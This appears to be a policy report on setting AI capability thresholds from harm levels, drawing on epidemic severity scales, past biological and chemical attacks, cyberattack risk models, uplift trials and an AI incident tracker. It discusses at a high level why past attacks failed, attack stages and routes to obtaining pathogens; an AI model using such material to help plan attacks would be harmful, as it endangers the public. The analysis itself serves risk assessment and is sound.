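*Use of Influenza Risk Assessment Tool for Prepandemic Preparedness* (Burke and Trock, 2018) describes how experts answer the tool's two questions. Together they score ten elements from 1 to 10, including how well the virus binds to human cells, how it spreads among laboratory animals and how much immunity people already have. Each expert scores at most three elements, which keeps them within their own field. The elements have different weights for the two questions, and the weighted average falls into a low (1–3), moderate (4–7) or high (8–10) band.

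In 2013, soon after China reported its first human cases of H7N9 influenza, the CDC had to rate the virus before anyone had results from animal transmission studies, which have the second-highest weight in the emergence score. The agency calculated that score three times, entering 1, 7 and 10 for the missing element, and got 5.2, 6.4 and 7.0. The impact score ranged only from 7.1 to 7.5. When the results arrived a month later, the emergence score was 6.4 and the impact score was 7.2.

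AI evaluators have the same problem when a slow laboratory study is unfinished. OpenAI has dealt with it by treating a model as past a threshold when the company could not rule that out. This is suitably cautious, but outsiders can't tell whether the model was probably past the threshold or only possibly. They could tell from a published range like the one for H7N9.

Burke and Trock warn that people often mistake the tool for a forecast. An H7N9 strain from 2017 had the highest risk of the 14 viruses they compared, but human cases almost stopped after China vaccinated its poultry. The CDC (2024) put an H5N1 virus from a Texas patient in the "moderate risk" category for a future pandemic while rating the immediate risk to the public as low. CIDRAP's *CDC review of two more US H5N1 viruses similar to earlier assessments* reports slightly lower scores for two later viruses. The Johns Hopkins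 Center for Health Security (2026) reported that by late May 2026 the United States had gone six months without a confirmed human H5N1 case, although the virus was still spreading in poultry.

None of this shows the ratings were wrong, but nobody has been able to check them against a pandemic. No virus the tool has rated has caused one, and COVID-19 came from a coronavirus, which the tool doesn't cover. A capability threshold for biology has the same weakness.

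### Which decisions each scale informs

The risk assessment tool helps with slow decisions made before an outbreak, such as which vaccines to stockpile. When experts compared ten related groups of H5N1 viruses against the existing US stockpile, one group scored 5.99. The government instead added a vaccine against a group that scored 5.61, after weighing the scores alongside production deadlines, contracts and the availability of vaccine viruses.

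The severity framework helps with decisions during a pandemic. For a disease in quadrant B, Reed and colleagues suggest slowing transmission and preparing for absences from schools and workplaces. For quadrants C and D, they suggest giving early treatment to everyone who falls ill and reducing spread to protect hospitals.

Officials switch scales when a virus starts passing easily between people. *Development of Framework for Assessing Influenza Virus Pandemic Risk* reserves the risk assessment tool for viruses that can't yet do so, and says that severity is the right measure for seasonal influenza. The World Health Organization (WHO) also uses different methods before and during a pandemic. *CEIRR Risk Assessment Pipeline executive reports on H5N1 highly pathogenic avian influenza* describes the WHO's tool for estimating how likely a virus is to cause a pandemic and how bad that pandemic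 would be. Once a pandemic is under way, the WHO grades transmissibility, seriousness of disease and impact on society and health care. *Establishing a COVID‐19 pandemic severity assessment surveillance system in Ireland* adapted this method for the coronavirus.

The CDC rates the severity of ordinary flu seasons as low, moderate, high or very high, using three thresholds that a season has a 50%, 10% and 2% chance of exceeding. A "very high" season should therefore come about once in 50 years. A regulator could grade cyber incidents this way, since they are frequent enough to provide the data, but biological attacks are much too rare.

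### Reporting an event before the deaths mount up

The International Health Regulations, a WHO agreement that binds nearly 200 countries, tell governments when to report an event to the WHO. Annex 2 of the regulations has four questions:

- Is the public health impact of the event serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

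A government that answers yes to any two of the questions must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. It must report even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS, without going through the questions. For a longer list of diseases, including cholera, pneumonic plague and Ebola, it must go through the questions but does not necessarily have to report.

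A single case of smallpox would rank low on any scale that measures outcomes, but nobody is known to have caught the disease since 1978, so a new case would almost certainly mean that the virus had escaped from a laboratory or been released deliberately. The regulations also apply to deliberate attacks. If they had been in force in 2001, the anthrax letters in the United States would have qualified as both serious and unusual, even though there were only 22 known infections. AI regulators could adopt a similar short list of pathogens and require developers to report any credible attempt to make one with a model's help, even if the attempt failed.

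### Where the company thresholds fall on the chart

The table places the companies' biological thresholds on the CDC's chart. These placements are inferences, since none of the companies uses the framework.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 1 | Give little more help than a search engine, or a minor advantage to experts | None |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Enable novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Severity 7, with any transmissibility; chemicals are off the chart |
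| OpenAI, Tier 3 | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a regulated or new pathogen without human help | Severity 7, with any transmissibility |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly help people with, for example, a science degree to make or obtain such weapons and use them | Same as OpenAI's Tier 2 |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replace the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to design and use a new weapon | Severity 7, transmissibility 5 |
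| Google, tracked level | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of "significant but not severe harm" | Mostly off the chart |
| Google, critical level | Help the same actors enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Unclear |

Only Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons has a clear position on an epidemic severity scale, because Anthropic compares the consequences to those of COVID-19. OpenAI's example for Tier 3 is a threat "comparable to a novel CDC Class A biological agent". The CDC's list of such agents includes smallpox, which spreads readily between people, and anthrax, which almost never does. Two threats that fit OpenAI's wording could therefore be at opposite ends of the transmissibility scale, or one could not fit on the scale at all.

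The chart also poorly matches the harm levels that governments and companies have chosen. An epidemic that scores 1 on both axes, in which 10% of Americans fall ill and 0.01% of those die, would still kill about 3,000 people, enough to count as severe harm by OpenAI's definition. The 2009 pandemic killed four times as many, yet the CDC places it in the "seasonal range". So almost any new pathogen that spreads across a large country would meet OpenAI's harm level, wherever it falls on the chart.

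The top square begins at about 770,000 deaths in the United States (25% of people fall ill and 1% of those die) and has no upper limit. A disease that made as many people ill but killed 30% of them, as smallpox did, would cause 23 million deaths and fall in the same square. The framework is useful for Anthropic's higher threshold because it can distinguish a pandemic like COVID-19 from a milder one, but it can't distinguish such a pandemic from a far worse one.

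Epidemic severity scales don't cover attacks with anthrax or nerve agents, which aren't contagious. The toll of such an attack depends on how many people the attacker exposes, so a regulator would do better to count casualties directly. With a contagious virus, the number of people infected at the start matters much less. If R0 is 2.5 and nobody intervenes, an outbreak that starts with one person lags one that starts with ten by only about two and a half rounds of infection, or roughly two weeks for the original COVID-19 virus.

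Attackers therefore need different abilities for the two kinds of weapon, even if the intended death toll is the same. To kill thousands with an agent that isn't contagious, they would have to produce and disperse a lot of it. With a contagious agent, the harder part may be getting a dangerous pathogen. None of the thresholds in the table makes this distinction, and Google's also cover radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI does use severity to set priorities. It tests biological capabilities first because biological threats could do the most harm.

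### What past attacks can show

As of December 2026, no biological attack with mass casualties is publicly known to have involved an AI model. Individuals and small groups have carried out few well-known biological attacks without AI, and those attacks killed few people.

| Attack | Attackers | Harm | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salmonella in Oregon restaurants, 1984 | Followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh | 751 ill, 45 of them in hospital, no deaths | They wanted to keep voters at home |
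| Anthrax in Tokyo, 1993 | Aum Shinrikyo | No known illness | They used a harmless strain |
| Sarin in Matsumoto and Tokyo, 1994–1995 | Aum Shinrikyo | About 20 deaths, thousands seeking treatment | Impure sarin and crude delivery |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | One US biodefence scientist, according to the FBI | 5 deaths, 17 other infections | Small amounts, sent by post |

These cases don't show how many deaths a given level of skill would cause, because a low death toll can reflect either a lack of ability or a lack of intent. The most skilled attacker did not kill the most people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at an army laboratory, sent the 2001 letters alone. Ivins died before any trial, and a panel of independent scientists later found that the laboratory evidence could not settle where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an expert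 who could probably have done far more harm, and some of the letters advised the reader to take penicillin. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and wanted to kill on a huge scale, but its biological weapons failed.

Aum is still the most useful case for setting a baseline. Anthropic's higher threshold refers to a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes. Aum had at least that much money and recruited science graduates from good Japanese universities. But it lacked the right specialists, and its biological weapons killed nobody despite years of work. This supports Anthropic's assumption that expertise was the main barrier, though only weakly, because it is a single case.

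Aum's record also shows why it matters whether a threshold covers deploying a weapon or only making one. The cult could make sarin, but its crude delivery did much to limit the toll. OpenAI's Tier 2 refers only to helping novices "create" a threat, whereas Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons requires help to "create/obtain and deploy" one. A model that could teach a novice to make a nerve agent but not to use it effectively would therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but might not meet Anthropic's.

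Even these small attacks come close to the lowest harm level. The Oregon poisonings put 45 people in hospital, just short of the "more than 50" killed or seriously injured in California's SB 53. The anthrax letters caused fewer than half as many casualties, but the FBI estimated the total damage at more than $1 billion, so they might have reached the law's financial threshold. For harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or more, developers have to use natural epidemics as reference points.

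### What developers assume when they borrow from nature

A natural outbreak usually starts with one infected person in one place, and many outbreaks die out by chance. In the simplest models, an outbreak from a single introduction dies out with probability 1/R0, or 40% when R0 is 2.5. If the same pathogen arrives five times independently, the chance that every outbreak dies out is only about 1%. Someone who releases a pathogen on purpose may leave less to chance, so judging by the number of natural outbreaks that died out could lead people to underestimate the danger of a deliberate release.

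Borrowing an epidemic scale also treats severity as fixed by the pathogen, although much of it depends on the people infected and the care they receive. Freitas and colleagues collected figures showing that COVID-19 had killed 4.2% of confirmed patients in Wuhan by early March 2020 but 0.9% in the rest of China. *Disease burden and clinical severity of the first pandemic wave of COVID-19* estimates that 4.54% of people with symptoms died in Wuhan's first wave, more than twice the American ratio for the 1918 pandemic. Severity also depends on countermeasures. The United States says it has enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, whereas nobody had a vaccine for COVID-19 in early 2020. A developer that uses COVID-19 as a benchmark should therefore state whether it assumes a population as unprepared as people were then.

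The choice of epidemic also matters. The CDC plots no past influenza season or pandemic in quadrant C, where many of the contagious agents that worry biodefence planners would probably fall. The West African Ebola epidemic is a better guide to these agents than past influenza. It killed roughly 40% of the 28,600 people known to be infected, but few people caught the disease outside Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Planners have prepared for the wrong epidemic before. Qualls and colleagues note that the 2007 American strategy assumed a severe pandemic, most likely from an H5N1 virus that would emerge overseas. The 2009 pandemic came from an H1N1 virus that probably emerged in Mexico, and health officials first identified it in California.

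The frequency of natural epidemics also doesn't indicate how often attacks will happen. Pandemics of respiratory disease have come roughly once every 20 years since 1918, too rarely for that average to reveal an added risk from AI. Even after a pandemic, investigators might not be able to tell where it came from. The H1N1 influenza that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from the early 1950s. Many scientists suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial, but the question remains unsettled almost 50 years later.

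## Deriving a capability threshold from a harm level

An evaluator needs to know the test result at which a developer should strengthen its safeguards. To derive that result from a harm level such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, someone has to estimate how often the harm happens now, decide how much more of it is tolerable, and model how attackers would use AI to cause it.

### Using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold

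*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. The paper argues that risk thresholds limit harm directly, whereas capabilities are only a proxy for harm but are far easier to measure.

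Most industries compare an estimate of risk directly with a limit. British nuclear regulators, for example, consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. American nuclear regulators also use risk limits indirectly, to help decide which general requirements to impose on power plants. Koessler and colleagues propose using risk limits in a similar way for AI, to help set capability thresholds and the safeguards attached to them.

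Starting from a harm level, a regulator decides how much AI may raise the exceedance rate. Koessler and colleagues advise stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. Next, the developer models the path from its AI model to the harm. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to write scenarios that specify the attacker, the weaknesses they exploit, their techniques, the stages of the attack and its estimated impact. After adding numbers to such a scenario, the developer can work backwards to the model ability at which attackers would cause the full tolerated increase. Evaluators then choose a test and a score on it to represent that ability.

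The regulator also has to say what the tolerance covers. The US aerospace industry once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast). It later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. The regulator would similarly have to divide a tolerance for cyberattacks among kinds of attack and among developers. If five developers each used all of it, the added risk would be five times what the regulator intended.

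Koessler and colleagues reviewed company practice in 2024 and found that developers mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom asked how likely that harm was. A threshold set this way can be too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences. It can also be too lax without anyone noticing, because a developer that never estimates the likelihood of harm can't check whether it exceeds a limit.

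### Are the estimates good enough?

Companies usually object that nobody can estimate these risks reliably, and Koessler and colleagues largely agree. There have been few incidents to learn from, so the estimates depend on modelling and expert judgement, which work poorly for rare disasters and miss dangers that nobody has thought of. The information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about malicious groups and society's weak points. And a risk threshold gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate, which is easy when the risk is so uncertain.

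Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. A company might even keep a capability threshold that its risk estimates suggest is too permissive, if it has good reason to distrust those estimates. This gives companies a lot of latitude, because a company under commercial pressure can nearly always find a reason to distrust an inconvenient estimate. It is much safer if outsiders can check the reasoning. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates, or require companies to ask separate assessors about separate stages of an attack, which makes it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall estimate.

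In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI, a non-profit that models AI risk, answers the objection with an example from nuclear history. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic attempt to calculate the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked the numbers, and the commission partly rejected the findings in 1979. But the study had also found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on. The Three Mile Island accident, later in 1979, began with such minor events. The study had also stated its assumptions, so reviewers could criticise specific ones.

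The comparison with reactors is limited because criminals and defenders, unlike pumps and valves, change their behaviour when a regulator publishes a study. A commenter on SaferAI's post pointed out that the number of attacks could rise sharply if they became very profitable, and that companies would spend more on defence once their losses grew. The commenter thought it would be better to show cybersecurity experts the model and ask them directly how much damage it would do in a year. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer and that a single total hides where they disagree, but conceded that it had not compared the accuracy of the two approaches.

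A better reply, which Koessler and colleagues also give, is that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model. When OpenAI set its High threshold for biology at "meaningful" help for novices, it judged how much risk a model may add, even if nobody wrote down a number. A written number might be wrong by a factor of ten, but an outsider can dispute it more easily than the word "meaningful".

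### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that cyberattacks costing $1 billion or more happen 0.2 times a year, or once every five years, and that a regulator tolerates an extra 0.02 a year, or one more every 50 years. A new model would draw in 400 low-skill groups that don't attempt such attacks today. Each would make 0.5 attempts a year, for a total of 200. They would use up the tolerance if their chance of success per attempt were:

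0.02 ÷ (400 × 0.5) = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Success here means causing a loss of at least $1 billion, which is much harder than breaking into a network. If the developer's safeguards stop 95% of the attempts, only 10 a year go ahead, and the threshold rises to 0.02 ÷ 10, or 1 in 500. If the model would give these groups a better than 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the developer can't release it without safeguards. If that chance is better than 1 in 500, safeguards that stop 95% of attempts aren't enough, and the developer has to improve them or withhold the model.

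In general:

threshold = tolerated increase ÷ (groups × attempts per group × share of attempts that safeguards miss)

The next table changes one input at a time to show how an error in it would carry through to the threshold.

| Change | Threshold without safeguards | Threshold with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 4,000 groups instead of 400 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
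| 2 attempts per group per year instead of 0.5 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Tolerated increase of 0.005 instead of 0.02 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Safeguards stop 90% instead of 95% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Safeguards stop 99% instead of 95% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

Because the inputs are multiplied together, a tenfold error in any of them moves the threshold by a factor of ten. If the developer is wrong by a factor of three, in the same direction, about the number of groups, their attempts and the share that safeguards miss, the threshold is wrong by a factor of 27. Independent errors usually offset each other in part, so a typical combined error is closer to a factor of seven.

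Estimates of how well safeguards work need particular care, because safeguards that stop 90% of attempts let through twice as many as safeguards that stop 95%. An average can also mislead if the most competent attackers are the ones who evade the safeguards. Suppose that 190 of the 200 attempts would have failed anyway and the other 10 came from groups skilled enough to get around a refusal. The safeguards could then stop 95% of attempts without preventing any successful attacks.

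The example assumes that the 400 groups would make no attempts without the model. If they were already making the same 200 attempts and succeeding once in 20,000, they would already cause 0.01 of the 0.2 events a year, and only the increase above that rate would count against the tolerance. The threshold without safeguards would then be about 1 in 6,700.

Evaluators can't measure a chance of 1 in 10,000 directly, because they would need about 30,000 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the true chance was lower. They can test part of the path instead. Suppose that 1 in 50 attackers who take control of a large company's network go on to cause a loss of $1 billion. The groups would then reach the threshold if they took control in 0.5% of attempts when the model had no safeguards, or in 10% of the attempts that got past the safeguards. Evaluators could give novices the model and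 a simulated corporate network to attack. If 29 independent attempts all failed, the evaluators could be 95% confident that the chance of taking control was below 10%. Showing that it was below 0.5% would take about 600 failed attempts, which is expensive with people but feasible if the model can run the attack by itself.

The threshold could therefore be a single success in 29 attempts. One success wouldn't prove that the chance of success was above 10%, but the developer could no longer rule that out. OpenAI used the same standard for Astra. The test could still overstate or understate the risk. A simulated network often has no staff defending it, which makes the attack too easy, but real criminals can spend months on a target and use better tools than the evaluators thought of.

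### Models of the path to a cyberattack

SaferAI has built much more detailed models of this kind. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the method, which is meant to support claims such as "if a model scores above this level on this test, we are 90% confident that the expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attack.

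One of the nine covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses by gangs of about ten people. To count the gangs, the researchers started with roughly 700 affiliates, the groups that rent ransomware from its developers. They assumed that 200 were gangs of the right size, that 40% of those attacked such businesses, that 40% both encrypted and stole data, and that 29% got in by exploiting a software flaw. That leaves about 10 gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. The researchers chose 200 attempted attacks per gang per year, with a range of 75 to 500, after their calculations gave 150, 350 and 400.

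A ransomware attack without AI has an estimated success rate of about 10%. The attacker must complete every step in a chain, including getting into the network (60%), running malicious code (50%), gaining higher privileges (70%), moving to other machines (65%) and deploying the ransomware (80%). Those five chances multiply to about 11%. If a model raised each to 90%, the product would be 59%, so moderate help at every step could make an attack about five times as likely to succeed.

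The central estimates imply 200 successful attacks a year (10 × 200 × 10%). The low ends of both ranges give 7 or 8, and the high ends give 2,000. The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the range is this wide before anyone has estimated what AI adds.

The researchers asked what attackers could do with a model able to solve test problems of increasing difficulty. The problems came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws that companies had paid rewards for. Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, gave estimates for small-business ransomware attacks, discussed them and then revised them. Each had to provide about 50 best guesses, along with ranges and reasons. According to SaferAI, the exercise cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, simulate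 five experts with different backgrounds.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. It appeared to reduce the damage from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies, but Murray and colleagues think this is partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. On the one model that both groups assessed, the human experts expected a much bigger increase in damage than the simulated ones, sometimes more than ten times as big. If the human experts are right, a threshold based on the simulated experts would probably be too lax.

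Murray and colleagues warn against using their exact numbers for decisions, and they have not yet checked their models against real incidents. The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders don't adapt. The models also estimate average damage per year, whereas the derivation above needs the rate of events over a given size. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the probability that damage exceeds a given amount, and that estimating the extremes separately would probably improve their models.

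Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley want to represent the path to harm as a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts can update when they get new evidence. SaferAI's models also take this form. The Berkeley researchers demonstrate the idea with phishing. They break AI's effect into more convincing messages, better targeting, automated infrastructure and greater volume, and also consider the countermeasures AI gives defenders.

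An example with invented numbers shows how the updating works. Suppose that 10% of people click on a generic phishing message and 40% on one tailored to them, and that evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a new model can tailor messages reliably. The expected click rate is then 19% (0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10%). Now suppose the model passes a test that 90% of capable models and 20% of incapable ones pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is capable rises to 66%, and the expected click rate rises to about 30%. A Bayesian network for a real attack would have dozens of such links, and every test result, survey or crime statistic could change the final estimate.

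Jackson and colleagues don't propose a definitive threshold. A network can show how much a test result changes the risk, but a regulator still has to decide how much risk is too much. The network also can't make up for missing evidence. If nobody knows how many criminals would switch to tailored messages, that link in the network is a guess.

### From a harm estimate to a test result

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, come closest to completing the derivation for cyberattacks. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year (90% interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion) and divide it among ten kinds of attack. They then estimate that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) would add $67.9 billion a year if anyone could use it through a public interface. They compare this with the $1 billion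 damage figure in California's SB 53. To keep the added damage below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them (1 ÷ 67.9).

All of these inputs except the estimate for total cybercrime are the researchers' own illustrative assumptions. They also compare a yearly total with a legal limit for a single incident, which they justify as an order-of-magnitude reference. About 73% of the total comes from phishing and other cheap, common crime. Hardly any single case of that would come near $1 billion, so SB 53 doesn't cover most of the harm they calculate. They also leave out AI's help to defenders. If defenders used AI to prevent three-quarters of the added harm from common crime, the total would fall to about $31 billion, still far above the limit.

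Anterola and colleagues choose a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network as the test. They propose that a developer should strengthen its safeguards once a model, given a fixed amount of computing power, completes the whole attack at least some of the time. No model had completed it before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, so both were past the proposed threshold by April 2026. Fixing the amount of computing power matters because models get further when they have more of it. The number of attempts matters too, since 2 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%.

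The researchers say that this threshold would stand even if their damage estimates changed, because it marks the point at which models became able to complete the attack at all. That makes it easier to defend, but it also means that they did not derive it from the harm level. A crude calculation suggests that a threshold derived from $1 billion of harm would be a completion rate of about 3%. This assumes that the roughly $18 billion of added harm they attribute to the more skilled kinds of attack would rise in proportion to the completion rate, which was 60% for Mythos Preview. A model with a 3% rate would fail all of 10 attempts about three-quarters of the time. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 100 attempts without a success.

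### From a virology test to an epidemic

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) used direct estimates of the final probability instead of modeling the path to a biological attack. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

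This connects a harm level to a test result in one step. The increase of 1.2 percentage points would raise the frequency of such epidemics from about one every 330 years to one every 67. If a regulator allowed the risk to rise by a tenth of the baseline, as in the worked example, the increase would be 40 times the limit. Leading models now far outscore expert virologists on the test, so the condition is no longer hypothetical.

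However, a regulator shouldn't attribute all 1.2 points to that one ability. An expert who imagines AI matching the virologists probably also imagines AI that is better at planning, coding and finding suppliers. If a developer removed the virology knowledge from its model, the risk might fall by much less than 1.2 points. The estimate is also hard to check because it doesn't show which step of an attack the experts expect AI to make easier.

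Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, spells out more of the steps from capability to harm. Righetti estimates that if AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That increase amounts to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion, and implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

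Researchers can try to measure the 10-point increase in a laboratory, unlike a score on a written test. The largest and longest trial of this kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on tasks similar to the steps for producing a virus. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. These figures give a rough 95% interval for the effect of AI from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 6, which is evidence against a 10-point rise for the AI of mid-2025.

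The trial wasn't entirely reassuring, because novices with AI were more likely to start a task and got further through the procedures. They might have finished more often with extra time. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to keep a sample sterile or what healthy cells look like. Hong and colleagues conclude that high scores on written tests may overstate how much models help in a laboratory. If so, a threshold based on the virology test alone would be triggered too early. But the models in the trial are now well over a year old, so the result is weak evidence of what a novice could do with current ones.

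A trial of this size can rule out a large effect, but it can't show that the effect is small enough to meet a strict tolerance. If the risk in Righetti's scenario rose in proportion to the share of capable graduates, a 10% increase over the baseline risk would correspond to less than 0.2 percentage points of uplift. A trial would need hundreds of thousands of participants to detect that. A developer who wants to use laboratory trials therefore has to accept a looser tolerance or combine the results with other evidence.

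After the trial, most participants in a follow-up survey slightly lowered their forecasts of a major outbreak in 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They thought that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. They evidently expected other obstacles to stop most attackers who had mastered the laboratory work. Generalist forecasters with strong records had predicted the trial's results better than biosecurity and virology specialists, so a regulator should be wary of relying on specialists alone for forecasts like the 1.5%.

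Anterola and colleagues tried to build a full model for biology but decided there was too little evidence to support a number. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing a pathogen to avoiding detection. Most existing tests cover planning and laboratory knowledge, but researchers have no agreed way to measure how much AI helps with stabilising or spreading a pathogen, where the consequences could be greatest.

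Multiplying the chances for each stage can also make an attack look less likely than it is, because attackers may have several ways to complete a stage. Someone who wants a pathogen could order its genetic material, take it from a laboratory collection or look for it in nature. If each route had an independent 10% chance of working and the attacker tried all three, the chance of getting the pathogen would be 27%. A developer who modelled only the first route would set the threshold almost three times too high.

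## Grading AI incidents across different kinds of harm

Basing a capability threshold on a level of harm requires guessing what attackers will try and how much damage they will do, and incidents are the best chance to check those guesses. AI incidents range from fatal crashes to sexual deepfakes, so a regulator who wants to learn from all of them needs a scale that covers different kinds of harm. The best-developed scale of this kind comes from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which grades events in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI.

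### Five levels and ten kinds of harm

A language model assigns the tracker's grades. According to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), the model first reads the reports, summarises the incident and lists the harms. It then rates each harm using only that list, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. The scale adapts a taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The table paraphrases four of its ten categories, as MIT FutureTech, a research group, presented them to experts in a forecasting survey.

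| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Brief local disruption at most | Contained breach of basic data at most |
| 2, Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Moderate to significant local disruption | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3, Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Regional disruption or failure of a critical service | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
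| 4, Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Regional to national collapse | Data on more than 1 million people |
| 5, Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Continental to global collapse | Global loss of privacy |

The other six categories are property damage, environmental damage, malicious content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, and democratic norms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now has three more, for psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to tell what is true) and child sexual exploitation. The survey version has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, so a cyberattack slightly more expensive than NotPetya would have no grade.

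Mylius doesn't claim that a given level is equally bad in every category. If it were, Level 4, which starts at about 100 deaths or $100 million, would equate one death with $1 million, and Level 5, which starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, would equate one death with $100,000. California's SB 53 implies $20 million per casualty. Ranking incidents by their highest level in any category would therefore give money 20 to 200 times as much weight, relative to lives, as SB 53 does. The tracker's website offers this ranking as one of its preset charts.

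The levels also only rank harms by severity, as *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) stresses. Level 4 for physical harm covers everything from a plane crash to an epidemic that kills 900,000 people. As with the Breakout Scale, average levels mean little. Four incidents at Level 1 and one at Level 5 average 1.8, while five at Level 2 average 2.0, so the second group looks worse even if the first includes a million deaths. Comparing exceedance rates within a single category is safer.

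### How incidents are spread over the levels

Giudici and colleagues analysed 1,498 incidents that the tracker had graded by June 10, 2026. Each incident has three ratings per category, for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the model inferred from the description. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) were at Level 1 and 10 were at Level 5. Ratings for direct environmental damage are even more skewed, with only one incident above Level 1 in a count on an older page from the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

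The 10 Level 5 ratings are doubtful. Under the survey's definitions, each of those incidents would have cost at least $100 billion, or $1 trillion in total. Leaving aside falls in share prices, no publicly known AI incident has directly cost anyone close to $100 billion. The model may have counted such falls. In February 2023, for example, Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after an advertisement showed its chatbot Bard making a factual error. SB 53 avoids this problem by excluding "loss of value of equity" from its definition of property damage, according to the California State Assembly.

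A regulator should therefore have a person check every incident at the top of the scale before using it as evidence. There are only 10, so this would take a few days. The middle levels have more cases, so a few wrong grades there would distort the counts less.

### What 272 experts forecast with the same scale

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the scale to forecast harm. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts took part over three rounds. For each AI risk in their field, the experts divided 100 points among the five levels according to how likely they thought each level of harm was by 2030.

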